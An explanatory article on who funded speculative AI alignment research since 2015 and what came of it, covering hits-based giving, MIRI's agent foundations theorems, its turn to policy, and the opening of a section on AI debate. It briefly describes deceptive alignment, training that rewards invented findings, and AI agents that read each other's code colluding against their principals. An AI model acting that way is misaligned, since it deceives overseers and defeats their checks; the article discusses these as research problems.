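# What became of the speculative alignment research bets funded over the last decade

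## Who paid for speculative alignment research, and what were they betting on?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Since about 2015, philanthropists, AI companies and, more recently, governments have funded speculative research on it. This research has included mathematics about idealised reasoners, schemes in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and attempts to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. The backers mostly expected any given project to fail, but they thought a success would matter a great deal once AI became much more capable.

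### How a network learns, and where that goes wrong

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turn an input such as a sentence into an output. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers start from random values, run the network on an example and compute a loss, a single number for how far the output fell from the wanted one. Then they shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

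*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* is the weights, ∇*L* is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and *η* is a small step size. Developers repeat this update an enormous number of times. For a language model, the loss at first measures how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs and developers train it towards the ones people rate highly.

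No one writes a goal into the network directly. Developers train it to earn a high score, which may be a poor measure of what they want. If people rate summaries of long documents they have not read, they may prefer a fluent summary with an invented finding to a dull but accurate one, and training then encourages invention. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah discusses this kind of problem as the "specification problem", or outer alignment, in *What's been happening in AI alignment?* A network can also score well for reasons that do not carry over to new situations. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is in training and would behave differently later. Good test results cannot rule that out if the model can tell a test from real use.

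The argument for starting in 2015 was about lead time, since no system was yet capable enough for this to be an emergency. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, comparing building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where acceleration comes first but somebody has to think about steering once the rocket picks up speed. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest philanthropic funder, thought it plausible that AI would match people across a wide range of mental tasks this century, but its staff thought it premature to say with any confidence which research would be relevant by then.

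These bets were speculative mostly because it was hard to tell whether the research was succeeding. The holder of an ordinary research grant can usually point to a product, or at least to colleagues who agree on what a good result looks like, but alignment researchers had neither. When Open Philanthropy explained its part in the 2015 grants, it did not expect to be able to say confidently how well the projects were succeeding, so it planned to track publications and conference talks. The value of a result also depended on how powerful AI would be built. A theorem about ideal reasoners could be very valuable if engineers build powerful AI from principles they understand, but nearly useless if they build it by training ever larger networks. Open Philanthropy thought the most significant risk of its grant was that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety, a risk it thought the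 whole field shared at the time.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy called this approach "hits-based giving". In an April 2016 statement with that title, its executive director Holden Karnofsky wrote that it was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value (the size of the payoff multiplied by its probability) was high enough. He gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He considered the two equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500.

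Karnofsky based part of his case on historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research that people now credit with setting off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the sole funder of the crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. He conceded that survivorship bias might have skewed these examples, though he did not think he had picked them from a huge pool. He also argued that philanthropists are better placed than governments or investors to back an idea very early, because they need neither a profit nor wide approval.

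More unusually, Karnofsky thought a hits-based funder should give up some of the usual safeguards. He did not want his staff to require strong evidence or defer to expert opinion, although he would have taken it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with them. He did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also accepted some risk of an intellectual bubble, and disclosed that he shared a house with friends from the same philanthropic movement. In place of the usual safeguards, he proposed judging a cause's importance, neglect and tractability, considering the best and worst plausible outcomes, and either knowing the field deeply or trusting somebody who did.

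The arithmetic behind hits-based giving is sound, but outsiders can hardly check whether a funder is doing it well. If ten independent projects each have the one-in-ten chance of success that the funder assigned to them, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty projects it is still 12%, so a run of failures is weak evidence of bad choices. Karnofsky compared this kind of giving to venture capital, but a venture capitalist eventually sees a sale price, whereas a funder of alignment research may have to wait for an AI system that does not exist yet to learn whether an apparent hit was real. He expected many observers to find such a funder overconfident and underinformed, and allowed that they might be right. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation has called itself since 2025, still counts hits-based giving among its central ideas.

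### The money, in date order

The first formal grant competition in the field came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million, and nearly 300 teams applied. In July, Kumar reports, the institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 of them, for up to three years. Of this, $6 million came from Musk's donation and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's contribution mattered more than its size suggests, because Musk's money had to be paid out in equal yearly parts over three years, and with that money alone the institute could hardly have backed shorter projects and still spent all of it.

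Only some of these grants were for alignment. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford studied how a machine could learn people's preferences by watching them, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a grant for work on superintelligent systems. Other grants dealt with autonomous weapons or the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy's staff noticed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented. They suspected that small budgets had discouraged strong applicants, since the institute awarding the grants had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. The gap looks worse in hindsight because deep learning went on to produce nearly every leading AI system of the following decade.

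Open Philanthropy's own giving rose from 2016, when, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, it made AI safety a focus area. MIRI was the clearest example of its willingness to fund long shots. The institute was founded in 2000 but took up full-time technical research only in 2013. Much of its work has concerned puzzles such as how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself, whereas standard theory, as Shah explains, keeps agent and environment apart. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations after a long technical review. A year later it committed $3,750,000 over three years. One admired machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of a MIRI result, and although Open Philanthropy's staff remained sceptical, they now saw a firmer case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".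 *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years and lists $7,703,750 for 2020, which brings Open Philanthropy's four general grants to $14.6 million.

It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a grant whose side effects people still dispute. By March 2026 its AI fund had made more than 480 grants, according to a copy of the fund's page kept by Longterm Wiki. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest, counts about $400 million in public grants for 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Those figures cover AI safety broadly, including policy. Longterm Wiki describes the fund's technical grants as aimed at near-term work on current kinds of models, so spending on long shots may not have grown at the same rate.

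Individuals and very small projects had a different source of money, the Long-Term Future Fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum, started the fund in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety, as one of its managers recalls in *Closing the LTFF*. Before it closed in 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The average grant was a little over $40,000, enough to keep one researcher going for some months. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), about a third of its lifetime total.

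Tallinn's money has mostly gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million he had donated. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and assessments for donors, who then make the gifts. Assessors rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each assessor. Tallinn's share of the 2024 round was $19.01 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the main round of 2026 reached $63.64 million. Theorists whom few other funders would support have received substantial grants this way, including $258,000 in 2025 for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. But the same round gave $1.5 million to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, so the fund's totals overstate what alignment research received.

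The FTX Future Fund was far bigger than either and lasted less than a year. A philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, it opened to the public in late February 2022 with the stated aim of learning how to give money away at scale. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to the fund's own figures, reported in Fortune (2022). That was more than four times the Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime total. The awards ranged well beyond AI and included $10 million for the biotechnology start-up HelixNano. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's whole team resigned on the 10th. In an open letter quoted in Fortune (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Researchers who had planned around that money had to find another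 backer or stop.

Companies paid for the rest. OpenAI, DeepMind (part of Google since 2014) and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, have all employed their own alignment researchers. They do not publish what these teams cost in salaries and computing, so there is no reliable total for the field. Company researchers had access to the newest models, which grants rarely provided. Open Philanthropy suspected as early as 2016 that safety research would do best close to cutting-edge AI work. Grant-funded and company research also shared people. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt all advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions in 2016. Christiano had led one of the projects in the 2015 competition, and went on to develop debate and amplification at OpenAI and then to found the Alignment Research Center. Amodei and Olah became co-founders of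 Anthropic. Some of this overlap was unavoidable with so few qualified people, but it made the bets less independent of one another than they appear from a list of funders.

| Funder | Years | Sums | Main recipients in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015–2018 | About $7 million to 37 teams | University groups, MIRI |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | From 2015 | $14.6 million in general grants to MIRI, 2016–2020; $30 million to OpenAI, 2017; over 480 AI grants by March 2026 | MIRI, OpenAI, many others |
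| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | Just under $35 million | Individuals, new projects |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | From 2019 | About $2 million at the start; $19.01 million in 2024; $63.64 million in the main round of 2026 | Small institutes, independent theorists |
| FTX Future Fund | February–November 2022 | $160 million awarded by September, for all causes | Mixed; many grants at risk after the collapse |
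| OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic | From about 2016 (Anthropic from 2021) | Unpublished | Their own staff |

The rows can't be added up to a total, because the funders also gave money to each other. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn as a donor in the 2026 round.

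### The four main bets

MIRI's agent foundations research sought a mathematical account of what it is to reason, decide and hold goals. It assumed that people would need such a theory to build powerful AI safely and would have time to find it. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the research especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. This method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, and that AI improves gradually enough for people to use weaker systems to help align stronger ones. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* treats this second assumption as far from certain. Work on eliciting latent knowledge tries to get a model to report what it knows rather than what a human evaluator would believe. It assumes that a capable model holds its knowledge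 in a form that some training method can reach, even where no person could check the answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's internals which computation it performs. It assumes that training produces structures people can understand, and that people will still be able to understand them as networks grow.

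## What did agent foundations produce, and why did MIRI stop paying for it?

Agent foundations was the oldest of these bets and the furthest from any working AI system. When MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, nobody knew what kind of program would first match a person's abilities, so the researchers there studied reasoning in general. They proved several striking theorems but did not find a method for aligning an AI system. By the end of 2024, MIRI had parted ways with its agent foundations team.

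### Why MIRI put theory first

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) warns that a superintelligent system would have reason to take resources that people are using, even if it had no humanlike desire for power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. MIRI wanted agent designs that tolerate errors. It also wanted a way for a system to learn what to value, because nobody can write down "beneficial behaviour" precisely. According to a summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI believed that doing theory early would make aligned systems easier to design later.

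Standard theory did not fit the problem because it separates the agent from its environment and assumes that an ideal agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real AI system is part of a world much larger than itself, may have to predict its own later behaviour, and may have parts that work against each other. MIRI called these problems "embedded agency".

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's director, described the aim in *2018 Update* as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not expect the solutions to be blueprints. Soares's example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but by the age of 20 he had learned the concepts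 that later mathematicians worked out and could think about infinity clearly.

Soares thought that ideas such as "optimisation", or "aiming" an AI system at a task, were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. The chess computer Deep Blue reasons only about a chessboard, so nobody needs to fear it taking over the world, however fast its hardware. Some alignment problems seem to appear only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what "reasoning about the real world" meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's laws.

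Soares acknowledged that engineers could build powerful AI without these concepts, which was a problem for the plan. Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory to guide it, and people ended up pursuing things, such as ice cream and video games, that often have little to do with reproducing. He feared that training ever larger networks would have a similar result. The theory therefore had to be ready before the systems were built, and nothing obliged AI companies to wait for it. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether MIRI was making progress. Soares wrote that the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most people elsewhere would see the work as purely academic.

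### Logical induction

MIRI's most fully developed result is logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented it in *Logical Induction* (2016), with support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition.

Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin toss that nobody has seen, but badly for facts that follow from what you already know and that you have not had time to work out. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, which nobody can manage without computing the digit.

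Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every statement φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the market sets a price *P*ₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and a price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives φ a 75% chance. A separate, slow process lists theorems. In the standard example, its list on day *n* contains every theorem that can be proved from Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) in at most *n* characters. If the market's prices are good, theorems should have high prices before they appear on the list.

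Traders put the prices to the test. A trader here is a program that looks at the price history each day and places orders to buy or sell at the current prices. It must be efficiently computable, which means that the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of labelling statements true or false that the listed theorems have not yet ruled out, and add up the trader's cash and shares under each labelling. If *T*ᵢ is the order on day *i* and *W* is a labelling still possible on day *n*, the value is

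*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ)

The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling, which means it can make unlimited profit at limited risk. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day *t*, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times *t* by then, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on. Its profit has no limit, so the market is not a logical inductor.

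A trader can profit from wrong prices even when no proof will arrive in time, as with distant digits of pi. Let the *n*th claim be that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and let the position of that digit grow so quickly with *n* that nobody could compute it by day *n*. Suppose also that these digits have no pattern an efficient program could use, so about one claim in ten is true. If the market prices the claims at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each. Over 1,000 claims, it takes in $300 and eventually pays out about $100, gaining about $200. If the price is 5 cents, it buys instead, spending $50 to collect about $100. Either way, it must limit how many unsettled claims it holds at once to keep its possible losses within a budget, but it can repeat the trade for ever.

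Traders can profit unless the price is near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches 0.1 as *n* grows. The price of that claim moves to 0 or 1 once the list of theorems reaches the digit, which may take a very long time.

Traders can exploit subtler mistakes in the same way. If the even-numbered claims were true more often than the rest, and an efficient program could detect this, a trader could buy only those. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must settle down.

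It is not obvious that such prices exist, because the traders react to the prices and the prices have to account for those reactions. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true and worth $1, while at 60 cents it is false and worth nothing. If a trader buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise, no price balances its orders. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

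Their algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one weighted mixture and uses budgets to limit each trader's losses. Each day it searches for prices at which the mixture can make at most a tiny profit. If any single trader could exploit the market, the mixture could too, and these prices prevent that.

This one condition implies much of what philosophers had asked of a good reasoner. In the limit, the prices are consistent probabilities. If a fast program generates a series of theorems that are slow to prove, their prices approach $1 long before the proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, although this kind of self-reference often leads to paradox.

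Nobody could use the algorithm as it stands. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal", and its guarantees hold only eventually. They also proved that no computable function can give the time a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem, since such a function would let you decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. Users also can't direct the algorithm towards a question they care about. A stripped-down version with a few fast traders might be useful in some narrow field, but Garrabrant and colleagues didn't test one. Soares instead valued the result because it gave "at least a clue" as to why people sensibly use words like "probably" in mathematics, which an AI system might also need to do.

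### Programs that read each other, and functional decision theory

MIRI's researchers also asked how ideal reasoners should deal with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, and two copies would then cooperate safely. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this approach is fragile, because adding one irrelevant comment to either program's code makes them defect.

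Barász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already described a sturdier program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots look stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it can act. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, removes the difficulty. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". The theorem is:

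If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it then proves φ, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

An opponent cannot take advantage of FairBot either, provided that arithmetic proves no falsehoods about these programs, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though it could safely defect. Barász, Christiano and colleagues designed PrudentBot, a variant that defects against such a program but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

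FairBot as first defined may search forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, under which two FairBots cooperate once they can check proofs up to some sufficient length *k*. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, lists how large *k* must be as a problem that is still open. Solving it for a specific proof system requires establishing a condition that Critch's theorem needs, then calculating the threshold. Levine calls the FairBot result "deeply surprising" and reports that researchers have now checked cooperation of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. He also warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for in ways that people could not detect.

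Functional decision theory reflects the same interest in programs that can predict each other. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. The two established alternatives are causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, and evidential decision theory, which considers what the act is evidence of.

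The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. A follower of causal decision theory takes both boxes, since the contents are already fixed, and usually leaves with $1,000. A follower of functional decision theory reasons that the predictor has in effect already run the function now making the choice, so it takes only the closed box and usually gets the million. In another case, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if he foresees that they will pay him in town. Neither established theory gives the traveller a reason to pay once they are in town, so the driver would leave a follower of either in the desert. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so the driver rescues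 them.

Many philosophers think taking both boxes is correct, so these winnings do not settle the matter. The theory is also incomplete, because an agent applying it must know what would happen if its function gave a different output. A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, so any other output is logically impossible, and in standard logic anything follows from an impossibility. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped logical induction would give sensible answers to such questions, but they had no guarantee that it would.

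### The undisclosed research, 2017–2020

MIRI changed direction soon after these results. It called 2017 a "big transitional year" in which it took on projects that relied much more on programming. Soares explained a year later that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual type of mathematician. It now thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, and it had more money to hire them.

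The most ambitious project was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training neural networks. Soares wanted the replacement to be as general as existing methods, though not necessarily as fast or convenient. Other projects looked for parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, or put deeper alignment problems into software to see what would happen. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and recruited Edward Kmett, one of its best-known developers.

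Outsiders learned very little else, because MIRI feared that new results might also help people build more powerful AI and had decided to keep them private by default. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris could say only that his part of the undisclosed work involved various kinds of mathematics and implementation. He could say more about his other duties, which included teaching at workshops on AI risk and managing grants for people to study machine learning for three months.

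In 2018, Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the new work to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually provide a way to attack all the basic alignment problems. He also reported a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda. He promised a paper "soon", but added "at least, eventually" because he was no longer spending much time writing papers.

In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, its highest annual spending between 2019 and 2023, and its team was at its largest. A MIRI employee later called an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

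The secrecy made the later programme's failure worse, because other researchers could not see which approaches MIRI had tried or why they had not worked. Logical induction did not align an AI system, but anyone can read the proofs and build on them. MIRI may have been right that publishing was dangerous, but outsiders cannot check that either.

### The turn to policy, and the end of the team

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while supporting both its older and newer research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. It would try to explain the danger of smarter-than-human AI to a wide audience and persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards it.

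MIRI's main reason, according to a 2024 update, was that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", both in its own offices and elsewhere. Some of its staff had also found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AI reached human level across the board, which left little time for slow theoretical work. The public was also more receptive than MIRI had feared. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the change and argued that research remained its greater strength beyond the short term.

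The agent foundations team lasted until 2024. MIRI's leaders considered giving it a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided to part ways. One staff member explained that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member still thought it was good that the field existed.

MIRI spent its money on new communications and policy staff instead of agent foundations because it thought they had a better chance of preventing a catastrophe. It was not short of money. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. Nor was the decision a judgement that the mathematics was bad. A MIRI employee later counted the team among the organisation's clear successes and credited it with ideas that had become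 basic to discussions of agency.

Some observers were still puzzled. If MIRI's campaign for a halt succeeded, somebody would have to use the extra time, and a slow theoretical programme would then look much more attractive. MIRI answered that it remained open to research whose value depended on a pause, but was not hopeful enough about this particular kind. One supporter of the team wrote an open letter against the split but decided not to publish it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that did not believe in their approach.

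### Where the people and ideas went

That independent home proved hard to build. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a small organisation, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little money. Researchers still mostly had to apply for funding individually, and the organisers were looking for someone to turn the network into a proper institution. Some of those involved thought an umbrella organisation and practical support would help people pursuing their own ideas more than a shared research agenda would.

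Theoretical work continued in several other places. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, went on to a separate programme at the Alignment Research Center. Three lines of work elsewhere have attracted particular interest.

**Infra-Bayesianism** is the closest to MIRI's original questions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed it for agents that are too small to hold a complete model of their world. Standard results about Bayesian learning usually assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, which such an agent cannot count on. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a whole set *C* of probability distributions rather than one, and chooses the policy *π* with the best worst case:

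max over *π* of [ min over *μ* in *C* of *E*(*U* | *π*, *μ*) ]

Here *E*(*U* | *π*, *μ*) is the expected payoff of policy *π* if *μ* describes the world. The agent can then make almost no assumptions about the parts of the world it cannot model and still have some guarantee about how well it will do.

**Natural abstractions** is John Wentworth's hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, because the world makes those concepts useful. For example, once you know the temperature of a gas, you can learn almost nothing more about one corner of the container by studying the opposite corner, and you can measure the temperature in either corner. Wentworth's mathematics defines these two properties precisely and shows that, under suitable conditions, two agents with different models must have matching concepts. If real AI systems meet the conditions, people might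 be able to find human concepts inside them and refer to those concepts when setting goals. It is much less certain whether concepts such as "honesty" behave like temperature.

**Singular learning theory** has a different origin. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain learning in models where many different settings of the parameters give the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Simply counting the parameters then exaggerates how complex a solution is. For a solution with average loss *L*, after *n* pieces of data, the theory gives an approximate score

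*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

and Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest score. The number *λ*, called the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. With little data, a crude solution with a small *λ* can win. As *n* grows, the first term outweighs the second, and a more complex but more accurate solution takes over. Learning can therefore move in distinct stages. Alignment researchers hope to use this to tell which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network has settled on, a question that Levine also recommends to mathematicians.

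### Has any of it reached a trained network?

Singular learning theory has come closest. A group including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet estimated learning coefficients throughout the training of small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and used the changes to identify stages of learning. These are measurements of trained networks, but they are a long way from showing that a large model has safe goals. The theory describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent, so researchers have to test how well its predictions carry over.

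MIRI's own theorems have had no comparable use. There is no public sign that a leading AI company trains or checks its models with a logical inductor or an infra-Bayesian agent. FairBot needs to be able to prove things about its opponent's behaviour, but the "source code" of a language model is mostly billions of weights, and nobody knows how to prove in advance what the model will do in a complex situation. Researchers have given language models versions of Newcomb's problem to see which decision theory their answers favour, but that tests the models rather than applying functional decision theory.

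Some of MIRI's concepts have spread much further than its mathematics. Soares listed early statements of "corrigibility", the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, among MIRI's contributions. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the term "deceptive alignment", and AI companies now test trained models for such behaviour. If deconfusion meant giving later researchers clearer questions, this is the best evidence that MIRI achieved some. It is weaker evidence that the theorems were useful, because researchers can look for deceptive alignment without knowing anything about Löb's theorem or markets in mathematical statements.

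In 2026 Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked on AI governance, made the most forceful recent case for the field. He argued that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently seeks deep scientific concepts. A great scientific theory can hold far outside the conditions in which people discovered it, whereas an engineering fix may fail on the first system that differs from earlier ones. Aligning AI much more capable than today's requires results that carry over in this way. Ngo disclosed that he now works in agent foundations, but added that he had been fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in AI safety.

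Critics replied that intelligence may be too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any tidy theory would rest on absurd simplifications. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, because a subject that nobody yet understands looks much like one that is irreducibly messy. He conceded that some subjects have stayed messy. His examples are also all successes, since people forget the elegant theories that explained nothing. Karnofsky admitted the same weakness in his own list of philanthropic successes. Ngo's examples show that a deep theory of intelligence is possible, but they are little evidence of how likely MIRI's approach was to find one.

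Another dispute was about whether theory or machines come first. One sceptic pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Someone replied that James Watt's improved engine drew on Joseph Black's earlier research into heat. In both accounts, theory advanced alongside working machines. MIRI had few relevant machines to study in 2014, but researchers now have plenty, which may be why singular learning theory has moved into experiments more easily than logical induction.

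An early contributor to the field, whom the FairBot paper credits with its main result, saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems that companies are now building. This person described agent foundations as "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy. Other critics asked why a deep theory of intelligence would help people control AI more than it helped them build it. Ngo thought it would, but accepted that he had not yet made that part of his case.

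## Did debate and amplification give people a way to check stronger AI?

Work on debate started from the training methods that companies already used, whereas MIRI hoped that AI developers would one day build on its theory. RLHF works only while people can tell a good output from a bad one, so a team at OpenAI looked for a way to reward a network correctly on questions that no person can judge unaided. In experiments, debate has since helped people and some AI judges, though often modestly. Its theory has improved considerably but still needs assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for real questions.

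### How the game works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a model by having it play both sides, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess and Go. After training, a user could take the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

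Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other left out. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument, and a debater loses if they change their answer partway through, for example from Alaska to Hawaii.

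Debate depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and AIs should learn it through training. Irving and his co-authors did not claim to know whether this holds for human judges, but they took encouragement from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

Replace the human judge with a program *H* that must finish in polynomial time. On its own, *H* can settle only fairly easy problems. If an AI system hands it a solution to check, it can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a very large Sudoku. When Alice and Bob alternate, Alice can win on a question *q* if

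∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₂), she has a further statement *x*₃, and so on until *H* accepts her case. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect players and enough rounds, *H* can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems a judge could settle by checking one written solution.

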